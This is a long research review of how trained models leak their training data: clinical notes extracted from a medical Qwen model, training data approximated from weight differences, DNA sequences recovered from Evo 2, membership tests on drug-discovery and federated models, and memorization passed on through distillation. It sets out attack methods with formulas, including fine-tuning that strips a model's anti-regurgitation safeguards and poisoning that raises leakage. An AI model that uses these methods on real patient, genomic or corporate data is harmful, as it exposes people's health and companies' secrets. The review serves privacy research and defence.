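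Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found much more leakage. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients at small family practices in the US. They tested how much the model would reveal to people who knew different amounts about a patient.

Someone who knew only public facts, such as the patient's age, job and number of children, got almost no text from the notes, and the model's output was no better than chance at showing whether the patient had a sensitive diagnosis. When someone knew the patient's name, date of birth, doctor, practice and latest visit date, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained text copied from that patient's notes. An appointment reminder contains roughly these details, so billing staff or a member of the household might well know them. The outputs also scored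 0.91 at indicating an abortion and 0.82 at indicating HIV, where guessing would score 0.5. To separate leakage from guesses based on age and sex, the researchers compared patients in the training set with similar patients outside it.

About 36% of the copied text was harmless template wording, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The researchers trained only on patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, to estimate the worst case.

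Two differences between the studies probably account for most of the gap. The Munich models were trained to write care plans, while the Qwen model was trained to predict the notes themselves. Szep and colleagues also started from medical text and looked for a name, whereas Ronaghi and colleagues did the reverse. Starting from a name is closer to what a suspicious employer or an abusive partner would do.

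The American notes also give reason to doubt that rare records are safe. A patient of a small rural practice may be unknown to the rest of the world, but their record can still be heavily repeated inside the dataset. The dataset held 14 notes per patient on average, and doctors often copy old notes into new ones, so the model could be trained on the same sentence about the same patient many times. A typical output drew on nearly three separate notes. For a data holder, the useful measure is the number of copies in the training set, including those that aren't exact duplicates.

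In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who can add material to a model's training data can increase the leakage of a separate record that the attacker has never seen.

### What the weights add

All of these attacks work through queries, so whoever runs the model can limit or filter the queries or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. By late November 2025, for example, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app. Once someone else has the weights, query limits and filters no longer apply, and nobody can make that person delete their copy. If the weights were stolen, the developer may not know that anyone is trying to extract training text from them.

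Weights also let an attacker read the exact probability of every token and choose how to search through the possible continuations, whereas a commercial service usually returns only text. Ahmed and colleagues note that earlier researchers used this access to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short opening and getting the same result each time. Even with no limit on queries, plain sampling will not recover every stored passage in practice, as shown by the astronomical number of attempts needed for some passages of *The Da Vinci Code*.

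Someone with the weights can also train the model further, which can weaken any safeguards its developer added to prevent it from reproducing training text. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further training led three models to reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the further training data.

Published weights can also leak the data that companies use in the last stages of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or refuse dangerous requests. Companies often keep this data secret even when they release the model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and Gu (2025) found that models readily reproduce such data. They compared texts by meaning because an exact comparison would have missed much of the resemblance. When they trained a base model (one that has not been through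 those last stages) on the extracted data, it recovered a meaningful part of the finished model's performance.

Publishing several versions of a model increases the risk of extraction. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) tested the Pythia models, whose developers released many sizes and training snapshots. Larger models leaked more on average, but some passages could be extracted only from a smaller model or an earlier snapshot, and others only with a shorter prompt. An attacker who combined snapshots extracted up to 1.5 times as much as from one snapshot, and combining several kinds of variation doubled the total. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced the leakage, but the attacker still gained by combining. The researchers prompted the models with actual training text and knew the right answers, so an outsider without either would do worse.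 Still, a hospital that published an updated model every year would give attackers another chance to extract the old records each time.

### Finding substitutes for the training data

Someone with a model's weights can also learn about its training data without generating any text. Many developers fine-tune a public base model on their own data. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to see exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

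John Morris, who also led the study of storage capacity, used this difference to look for training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a large pool of public documents for a set that would have changed the base model in the same way. The fine-tuned model first labels every document in the pool. The researchers then calculate how a training step on each labelled document would move the weights. If θ₀ stands for the base weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and u(x) for the movement that document x would cause, they look for the set of documents B with the largest value of

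Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over every x in B.

The product is large when a document pushes the weights in the same direction as the real fine-tuning did. To save computation, the researchers look only at the model's last layer. They also choose documents one at a time, taking account of those already chosen. When they instead took the thousand documents with the highest individual scores, these were nearly alike, and a model trained on them did worse than one trained on a random selection.

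The main test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The researchers selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new model on them, and measured its accuracy on real news articles. They repeated this for a model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories and one that judges whether film reviews are positive.

| Task | Random public passages | Selected public passages | Real training data |
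|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The selection closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data for news, and about a third for film reviews. The fine-tuned model labeled the random passages too, and those labels alone brought the news classifier to 65.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

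This method does not recover the records. The selected passages came from Wikipedia and the real ones were news articles, so none of the selected passages could have been a training record. They were hardly more similar to the real data than random passages were. On a scale where lower means more similar, the selected passages scored 1.07 and the random ones 1.11, while a sample of the real articles would have scored about 0.69. The selected passages were substitutes that teach a model roughly the same thing. If the pool does contain some of the real training data, the method can help an attacker locate it, but those records would already be public.

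The method also works only if good substitutes exist. With film reviews as the pool for the encyclopedia task, the new model's accuracy was only 11%. Wikipedia covers most of what appears in the news, but it has nothing like a drug company's measurements of its unreleased compounds. The method is therefore a smaller threat to unusual data than the news result suggests. In addition, the attacker needs the base weights, which a thief may not have if the developer trained its own base model in private.

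Two methods from 2026 produce summaries of the data instead. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories. It creates a series of models between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and measures how strongly examples from each category would push the weights along that path. A small network, trained on mixtures the researchers created, then converts these measurements into proportions. With BERT, an older language model, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category. With GPT-2, they were off by 10.4 points. Assuming equal shares would have given an error of 15.4 points.

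An attacker using this kind of property inference must know the categories in advance and have labelled examples from the same source as the training data. Few outsiders meet both requirements for restricted data, although a rival hospital with similar records might come close.

The other method needs less knowledge. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs ordinary web text through the base model and the fine-tuned one, and lists the words whose scores fine-tuning raised the most. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking gives the word "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. The method still worked when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much general text as specialized text. It also found words related to more than a third of the hidden biases that other researchers had planted in models. It would work without the weights if a service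 revealed the full scores for the next word.

The output is a list of topic words, and nobody could reconstruct a document from it. Words like "fracture" and "implant" reveal nothing sensitive about a hospital, but if an intelligence agency has fine-tuned a public model on its own files, the subjects of those files may be among the things it most wants to hide.

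## Recovering sequences and identifying records in genomic and molecular models

Researchers have tested models of DNA and drug molecules for leaks much less often than text models, although hospitals and drug companies closely guard the training data. The results are also harder to interpret. A chatbot that writes out 50 tokens of an old web page word for word almost certainly trained on that page, but a DNA model that writes out 500 letters matching a genome in its training data may not have memorized them from that genome.

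### Why a match in DNA proves less

DNA has only four bases, so short sequences can match by chance. There are 4^21, or about 4.4 trillion, possible strings of 21 bases. A random corpus of 8.8 trillion bases, the size of the one used to train the DNA model Evo 2, would contain any given string of that length about twice.

Longer matches rarely happen by chance, but they often result from shared ancestry. Related organisms inherit long stretches of the same DNA, so a model that has learned one virus well can produce hundreds of bases that also match related viruses. Other stretches repeat the same few bases, and almost any model can continue those. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats close similarity alone as weak evidence of memorization.

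Two people's genomes differ at roughly one base in a thousand, so a model that produced a long stretch of ordinary human DNA would nearly match everyone in its training set. A person is identifiable by the scattered bases where they differ from others, so a model would have to reproduce those bases correctly to reveal whose DNA it was trained on.

### Extracting phage and plasmid DNA from Evo 2

Mao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Its training corpus is public, so they could check the model's output against it. They used the corpus's records of bacteriophages, or phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main genome and can pass to one another). They split these records into two halves, took prefixes a few hundred bases long from one half, and used the other only to check the results.

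The attacker in this experiment sees only the model's outputs and checks whether they agree. Evo 2 picks each base at random in proportion to its probability, so several continuations of the same prefix normally diverge. If they are nearly identical over thousands of bases, the model must strongly favour one sequence, possibly because it has memorized that sequence.

Low perplexity, which means the model is confident in its output, is the usual sign of memorized text, but it did not help here. In a side experiment, Mao and colleagues took the lowest-perplexity output from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data closely enough to count as a match, and 26 were too repetitive or too simple. Other outputs that did match tended to have higher perplexity than the rest.

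The main experiment had 304 runs, and most of what it produced dropped out at one stage or another.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Continuations requested from the model | About 2.7 million |
| Groups of nearly identical continuations | 888 |
| Groups that match at least 500 bases of a training record | 85 |
| Groups that match only one record and are not repetitive | 22 |
| Of these, groups with no relative at least 99% identical in the attacker's half | 11 |
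| Groups with no relative at least 98% identical in the attacker's half | 4 |

Mao and colleagues report a success rate of 9.57% for the attack, or 85 matches in 888 groups. Of the 85 matches, 45 reached 1,000 bases, and the longest covered all 5,000 bases of the continuation. The 22 unique matches came from 14 separate regions of DNA, because some regions turned up more than once. "Unique" means the sequence matched one record in the half of the corpus used for checking. The rest of the corpus may contain more copies of the sequence, which would help explain why the model memorized it.

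The last two rows of the table deal with shared ancestry. If a matched sequence closely resembles one in the half that supplied the prefixes, the model may have reproduced the one the attacker already had. Removing such cases halved the 22 matches, and the stricter screen left four. Three of these overlap on a single phage genome and are about 3,500 bases long, while the fourth is a 517-base piece of a plasmid. The attack therefore recovered two regions that the attacker could not have found nearly intact in their own collection of the same kind of DNA.

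When the researchers also applied the 99% screen to smaller groups of matching outputs, 21 of 27 phage groups passed, but only 5 of 57 plasmid groups did. The low plasmid count is to be expected, because bacteria pass plasmids to one another. The groups that passed the 98% screen also passed at 95%, so they were not borderline cases.

The 2.7 million continuations yielded only two regions. Each continuation took between 100 and 150 seconds on an A100, a common data-centre chip, so a single chip generating them one at a time would need about ten years. The 9.57% success rate understates this effort because it excludes all the prefixes whose continuations never agreed. The 85 matches are less than 0.1% of the roughly 91,000 prompts. However, the researchers checked the outputs against only half of the phage and plasmid records, so they would have missed anything the model reproduced from elsewhere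 in its corpus.

The attacker also had an advantage because the prefixes came from the training corpus. An outsider trying to recover a restricted collection would usually have to use prefixes from related organisms whose sequences are public. Longer prefixes produced more matches, but most were short. Another 20 runs on messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, produced one unique match, 531 bases long.

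Mao and colleagues compared the outputs only with training data, so their experiment lacks the control that Cooper and colleagues call for, which would show how often Evo 2 produces sequences that were not in its training data. The experiment also can't show whether a person's genome would leak, because an output counted as a match if 99% of its bases agreed with the record, and any two people's genomes are more alike than that.

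### Planted sequences in four genomic models

In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of shared ancestry by using canaries, which are artificial records planted in training data to measure how much of them leaks later. Each of their 100 canaries was a random string of 64 bases. A random string shares no ancestry with other sequences, so a model that favours it must have learned it in training.

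The researchers fine-tuned four models on sets of 1,000 sequences, each 256 bases long. One set was random, and the others came from the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, and promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on). They planted 25 canaries once each, 25 five times, 25 ten times and 25 twenty times. Then they gave each model the start of a canary, searched for likely endings, and checked where the true ending ranked. They also measured each model's perplexity and ran a membership test.

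| Model | Parameters | Canaries recovered after 20 copies | Perplexity on canaries | Perplexity on unseen sequences | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 88–100% | 3.8–3.9 | 3.8–4.0 | 0.72–0.76 |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 18–40% | 25–62 | 15–36 | 0.73–0.74 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15% | 1.7–1.9 | 2.5–3.0 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 100% (about 69% in the random set) | 2.5–3.2 | 3.8–4.0 | 0.70–0.79 |

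Repeating a canary in the training data made recovery much more likely for some models but had little effect for others. SimpleDNALM, a small model built for comparison, recovered 8–12% of the canaries that appeared once in its training data and nearly all of those that appeared twenty times. DNABERT-2 recovered 12–15% regardless of the number of repetitions. Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, recovered every canary planted among real DNA, even those that appeared only once.

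An auditor who used only one of these measures would have cleared a model that another measure flags. DNABERT-2 looked safe in the recovery test, but its perplexity was much lower on the canaries than on unseen DNA. SimpleDNALM showed the reverse pattern. HyenaDNA's perplexity was higher on the canaries than on unseen sequences, so a perplexity check would have found nothing, but its membership score was about the same as the other models'. Nemecek and colleagues therefore rate each model by its worst result. They suspect that DNABERT-2's memorized sequences are harder to extract with a prefix because it was trained to fill in hidden bases instead of predicting the next one, but they did not test that explanation.

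They fine-tuned Evo with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This clearly did not limit memorization here, though some developers might expect it to. But Evo was by far the largest model and the only one they trained this way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

There are two reasons to be careful with the recovery figures. First, the canaries made up a large share of the training data, with 25 canaries at each of the four levels producing 900 planted copies alongside 1,000 real sequences. Second, the figures are hard to reconcile with the perplexities. Guessing at random among four bases gives a perplexity of 4, and SimpleDNALM's average on the canaries was barely below that. A model with such a high perplexity would hardly ever generate dozens of bases correctly. Since the test ranked the true ending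 against other candidates, a "recovered" canary may be one that the model could pick out of a list, which is a smaller leak than generating it.

Even a partial leak of a real genome could do lasting harm, because nobody can replace their genome. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a few hundred variants are enough to identify most people with the help of consumer genealogy databases. A genome also reveals a good deal about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to take part.

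### Testing whether a record was in the training set

The simplest membership inference test checks how confident the model is about a record, but models are also confident about easy records they have never seen. A better test compares the model's confidence with what it would have been if the model had not been trained on the record.

The likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini and other researchers introduced in 2022, estimates this with shadow models. These are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. If a model gives the correct answer for the record a probability p, its score is

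s = log(p / (1 − p)).

The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the shadow models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that did not. The ratio is then

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out),

where s is now the target model's score and N(s; μ, σ) is the height at s of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose that shadow models average 3 with the record and 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the target scores 3. The ratio is e², or about 7.4, so this score is about seven times as likely if the target trained on the record.

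What the attacker can conclude from this ratio depends on how likely they thought membership was beforehand. If half of the candidates were in the training set, a ratio of 7.4 raises the probability for this one to 88%. If only one in 1,000 was, the probability is still below 1%. Many experiments use about as many members as non-members, which makes an attack look more reliable than it would be for someone looking for a few patients in a whole city.

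The test is close to useless on a large model's original training data. Duan and other researchers tried membership attacks on language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing when the training corpus was large. Training on a record once or twice among billions of others barely changes the model, so the two bell curves nearly coincide. Some attacks had appeared to work only because the members and non-members differed in other ways, such as one group of documents being newer.

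Small fine-tuning sets are different because each record has more influence on the model and is usually repeated many times during training. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) shows how sharply membership can become easier to detect as the group shrinks, although it used a statistical method that finds shared patterns across donors rather than a neural network. A membership test on a site's own results scored 0.61 with 130 donors per site and 0.98 with 20. Hospitals that study rare diseases often have to work with groups that small.

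An average score can also hide the people most at risk. According to Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026), researchers found that membership attacks on medical models may disproportionately expose underrepresented groups, and that current risk assessments do not account for these patients. A hospital could measure a low average risk while an attacker could still pick out the few patients with unusual records.

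What membership reveals depends on how the holder chose the records. Membership in a rare-disease study can reveal that a person has the disease, while membership in a general health database reveals little more than that they signed up. The attacker must already have the person's DNA or medical record, so the typical threat is someone who has a sample and wants to learn about the person's health. Such attacks are older than modern AI. In 2008, Homer and other researchers showed that summary statistics could reveal a person's presence in a pooled DNA sample even when that person had contributed only 0.1% of it. NIH responded by restricting public access to summary results from genetic studies.

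### Compounds in drug-discovery models

Drug companies use models that predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. A company might let outsiders query such a model to attract collaborators or customers. In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could work out which molecules the model was trained on. Several of the researchers work at AstraZeneca, which has its own compounds to protect.

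The researchers used four public datasets as stand-ins for private ones. They applied a strict standard, counting how many training molecules an attack could identify before it first mistook another molecule for training data. The smallest dataset had 859 training molecules and concerned whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. In a typical run, the likelihood-ratio test identified 23 of the 859, compared with 2 for guessing. Combined with a second, related attack, it identified 53. If the attacker accepted 10 false positives, the likelihood-ratio test alone identified 100.

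The share of molecules that the attacks identified fell as the datasets grew. In each of the two largest datasets, with about 49,000 and 138,000 training molecules, only one of the two attacks beat guessing at the strict standard, and it was a different attack in each. These results are somewhat reassuring for a company with a very large library.

Of the 23 molecules that the test identified, 21 belonged to the less common class, the molecules that cannot enter the brain. In the larger datasets, the leakage rate for the less common class was up to 20 times the overall rate. When a company screens a library against a disease target, most molecules do nothing, and the less common class is the few that work. Molecules unlike the rest of the training set also tended to be easier to identify, and a company's newest chemistry is likely to fall into that group. Even if only 2% or 3% of all the molecules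 leak, the share may therefore be much higher among the compounds that matter to the company.

The attack can only confirm a guess, since the outsider must already have the molecule's structure. This can still be valuable to a competitor. A company considering a new compound could query a rival's model, learn that the rival has already tested the same molecule, and infer that the rival is working on it.

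The experiment also assumed that the attacker could train shadow models on similar molecules, which Krüger and colleagues acknowledge might be difficult for truly novel compounds. The strict standard is easier to meet in an experiment than in practice, because the researchers could see where the first false accusation fell, while a real attacker has to choose a cut-off without that information.

How much a model leaked depended heavily on how it represented molecules. Many models turn a molecule into a list of ones and zeros that records which fragments it contains. Others treat it as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. The graph models leaked about two-thirds less on average at the strict standard, and on the two largest datasets neither attack did better against them than guessing. They predicted as well as most of the alternatives, and better on one dataset,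 so the extra privacy did not reduce accuracy in these tests. Krüger and colleagues did not explain why graph models leak less.

### Models that drug companies train together

Several drug companies have trained models jointly with their competitors using federated learning. Each company trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model updates to a central server, which adds them up and returns the total to everyone.

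The largest published example is MELLODDY, a European project in which ten companies trained on about 20 million compounds. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-part model. The companies trained a trunk together, and each kept its own head, which turns the trunk's output into predictions for that company's experiments. The joint models were typically about 4% better than a single company's at sorting active molecules from inactive ones.

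A company's data could leak even though the company did not share them directly. In *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) analysed the risks for this kind of project and built membership attacks to measure them. From the changes that one company sent out, an attack could determine with more than 90% accuracy whether a particular compound was in that company's data. Whoever ran the server, or anyone who intercepted the changes, could have used this to check what the company was working on.

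MELLODDY's main defence was secure aggregation, which hides each company's contribution inside the total. In the simplest case, two companies with updates a and b agree on a secret random number r. One sends a + r and the other sends b − r. Neither number means anything to the server, but

(a + r) + (b − r) = a + b.

The MELLODDY companies added a further secret number so that the server could not read the total either.

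Secure aggregation hides which company contributed a compound, but a company could still run a membership attack on the total and learn that one of its nine partners had tested a given molecule. If the signal weakened after a partner left the project, the company could work out that this partner had tested it. Pejo and colleagues showed that statistical tests can detect such a change. As a legal remedy, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. Differential privacy would also have prevented the attribution, but Pejo and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy intolerable.

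The ten companies accepted the remaining risk. They assumed in their analysis that the attacker was a partner or the server and that everyone followed the agreed procedure, and they did not cover hackers or rivals outside the project. However, one of the attacks uses the values that the finished trunk computes for a molecule, so anyone who stole the trunk could try it.

In a newer project using a different kind of data, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with a molecule attached to it. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that they used 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 private structures held back for testing, the model placed 46.8% of molecules correctly, up from 28.9% before fine-tuning. The gain is much larger than MELLODDY's and will make such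 projects harder to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

Less is known about what this model leaks. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* claims that testing with attacks "confirms that trained models do not leak sensitive information", but gives no figures. Because Apheris supplies the technology, outsiders have good reason to want to see the test results.

Results from AlphaFold 3, a similar model trained on public structures, suggest what to test for. Many enzymes close around a molecule when it attaches and stay open otherwise. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand induced domain motion* examined 82 such enzymes. For those that appear in the public archive more often with a molecule attached than without one, 75.5% of the predictions showed the closed shape even when the researchers supplied no molecule, because the model was reproducing the shape it had seen most often.

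If the jointly trained model does the same with private structures, a company could compare the joint model's predictions with those of the public version. A protein that appears closed only in the joint model's predictions might be one for which a partner has found a molecule that binds. The company would then have learned something about the partner's research, even though no structure had leaked. It is not yet known whether the effect is strong enough to exploit after fine-tuning.

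The participating companies own the resulting model's weights, so the secrecy of all five collections now depends partly on how well each company protects its copy. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project, which adds results from large screening experiments and measurements of how strongly molecules bind. Both kinds of data are much closer to those on which the membership attacks of Pejo and Krüger succeeded.

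## How distillation copies what a model can do

Even if the five companies protect their copies of the joint model, a rival that can query it could try to imitate it through distillation. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers mostly distil their own models, because a small student costs less to run than a large teacher, but outsiders have distilled commercial models without permission.

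### Three steps and two kinds of output

Distillation starts with a set of inputs, such as maths problems or the structures of molecules. The developer doesn't need to know the answers, because the teacher model will supply them. The developer sends each input to the teacher, often several times, and collects the outputs. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes an optional next step, which filters the outputs by how the teacher's answers are distributed or how hard the problem is. Finally, the developer trains the student model on the inputs and outputs.

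In hard distillation, the output is text. If the teacher answers question q with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | q) + log p(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens. This is ordinary next-token training on text that a model happens to have written. Query access is enough, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) calls it the practical option when a closed model hides its probabilities.

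Soft distillation uses more of the teacher's output. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets,

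T² · Σᵢ pᵢ(teacher) · log[pᵢ(teacher) / pᵢ(student)],

which is zero when they match exactly. The factor T² makes up for the smaller weight adjustments that a higher temperature would otherwise produce. Soft distillation needs the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the full probabilities, so ordinary query access to a chatbot isn't enough. The two models also need compatible vocabularies.

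Suppose a drug company's model sorts compounds into three classes, and gives one compound scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages the liver | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Damages the heart | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A hard label would contain only the first class. From the probabilities, a student can also learn that this compound looks more like one that damages the heart than a harmless one. If a student gives liver damage the correct 0.87 but swaps the other two probabilities, hard distillation doesn't penalize the mistake, because the loss depends only on the 0.87. The soft loss is 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2, so a higher temperature gives more weight to the ranking of the unlikely answers.

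Researchers disagree about how much of distillation's success this extra information explains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of several explanations, and its best student models were trained at a temperature of 1.

### Whether students inherit memorized text

A student that imitates a teacher might also pick up the records the teacher has memorized. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. The teacher was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on a million passages of web text. The student was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that learned from the teacher by soft distillation on the same passages. The baseline was another 1.4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the passages in the ordinary way. They tested each model for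 discoverable memorization, using prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens, and repeated the experiment with other data and model families.

| Models and data | Memorized by teacher | Memorized by baseline | Memorized by student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| OLMo-2, web text | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

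In the main experiment, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. The teacher and the baseline had also memorized nearly everything else the student memorized, and most of that text was repetitive enough to compress well. Borkar and colleagues think the training target explains the difference. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give a high probability to the next token in the passage, even when it has learned no pattern that predicts that token. A soft-distilled student that can't match its teacher's certainty can spread its probability over several tokens instead.

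Passages that only the teacher and student memorized made up a larger share of the student's memorized text in the other model families, at 13% for OLMo-2 and 27% for Qwen-3, compared with 2.5% for Pythia. The OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 students also learned much more from their teachers, each closing 78% of the perplexity gap between baseline and teacher, while the Pythia student closed 19%. Three families are too few to show that better students inherit more memorized text, but the result of 18 in 1,955 shouldn't serve as a general rate.

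Hard distillation passed on somewhat more of what the teacher had memorized. The researchers had the Pythia teacher continue the first 50 tokens of every passage and trained a second student on the results. Both students memorized 0.07% of the passages, but the second inherited 50 that only the teacher had memorized, about 2.7 times as many as the soft-distilled student. Both counts are tiny out of a million passages, but hard distillation is available to someone who can only send queries.

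A company that distils its own model can identify and remove the passages that the student is most likely to memorize. Borkar and colleagues used the teacher's perplexity and the text's compressibility to predict almost perfectly, before training a student, which passages it would memorize. When they removed the 706 passages that the first student had memorized, a new student memorized four others.

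Dankers and Raunak (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, after training translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each of five language pairs. The teacher learned from the original translations, and the student from the teacher's translations of the same sentences. The student reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than a baseline of the same size trained directly on them. It also showed 57% more extractive memorization, in which a model produces the whole original translation after reading at most three-quarters of the source sentence. For instance, a student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" without reading the Polish words for "in football".

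In both studies the student memorized less than its teacher, but the results differ on whether it memorized more than a baseline model trained directly on the data. The choice between hard and soft distillation can't fully explain this difference, because Borkar's hard-distilled student also memorized less than the baseline. A more likely reason is the amount of original text in the teachers' outputs. The translation teachers reproduced an average of 18.4% of the original translations exactly, so their students trained on millions of original sentences. Borkar's teacher could exactly continue only about one passage in 300.

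The measures also differ. A sentence may have only one or two natural translations, so a good translator will often produce the original wording without having memorized it. Even the football example could be a sensible guess, since a "national team" with no sport named is usually a football team. An exact match of 50 tokens of web text is much stronger evidence of memorization.

In each of these experiments, the student trained on inputs from the same dataset as the teacher, a limitation that matters more for restricted data than the disagreement does. Borkar's soft-distilled student was trained on the full text of every passage on which the researchers later tested it. This setup fairly represents a hospital that compresses its own system to run on cheaper machines. But an outsider has no patient files to use as inputs, so the experiments don't show what someone would get from the outputs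 alone.

### Students that never see the records

Some companies have used distillation to protect privacy, on the theory that a student trained on public data can't reveal anything about the private data used to train its teacher. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that this protection is limited. Membership attacks on students could identify the teacher's training records even when nobody had queried the teacher with those records.

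Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues repeated the test with language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They split 11,000 examples of instructions and responses in half, trained teachers on one half and distilled them into students using the other. Depending on the distillation method, membership tests scored between 0.64 and 0.83 on the students, where 0.5 would be guessing. The best tests on the teachers scored above 0.9. Smaller students leaked less. Of the methods, training on text the teacher generated leaked the most when the attacker had to keep false accusations rare, which fits Borkar's finding about hard distillation.

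These scores are less useful to an attacker than they look. When the tests on the largest GPT-2 student wrongly flagged 5% of non-members as members, they correctly flagged only about 7% of the actual members. The two halves also came from the same collection, written by the same company's employees in the same two months. A rival hospital might have inputs that close to the private data, but most outsiders would not.

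The researchers also checked whether the student reproduced the private records themselves. For 11.35% of the examples, the student reproduced as many tokens of the private response as the teacher did. They did not measure how much of these responses a student trained without this teacher would have reproduced. Apparent memorization was highest in classification and questions about a supplied text, where a competent model can often find the right words in the prompt.

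Data without any pattern gives cleaner evidence. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, randomly assigned one of three labels to each of a set of random points and trained a small network to memorize them. A student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points. It correctly labelled about half of the remaining, unseen points, although no rule connected the points to their labels. A student trained on the labels alone got about 30%, no better than chance.

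In a second experiment, the teacher was a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that had memorized 3,830 sums in an unusual kind of arithmetic without learning how to add. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for enough of those sums, at a temperature of 10, got all the rest of the memorized sums right. They did no better than the teacher on sums outside its training data, so they had copied its memorized answers rather than learned to add. This effect disappeared at low temperatures. Behrens and Zdeborová explain that enough soft outputs determine the teacher's behaviour on every input, including the memorized ones.

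These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and nobody could collect enough outputs to reconstruct a large language model this way. A narrow scientific model may be more vulnerable because its output is often a probability, such as the probability that a compound is toxic. Ordinary customers therefore receive probabilities that a chatbot company would withhold.

### Skills transfer more easily than facts

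Most people who distil a model want its abilities, not its training records. Some abilities depend on facts that the student lacks, while others require only a better use of what it already knows. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested the two separately. The facts were entries in arbitrary tables that give an answer digit for each pair of digits, so a model can know an entry only by having learned it. The skill was combining several lookups in the right order. The student began with 20 tables and could do chains of lookups, in which each step uses the previous result. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could also work through branching problems, in which a model must keep one result while it computes the next.

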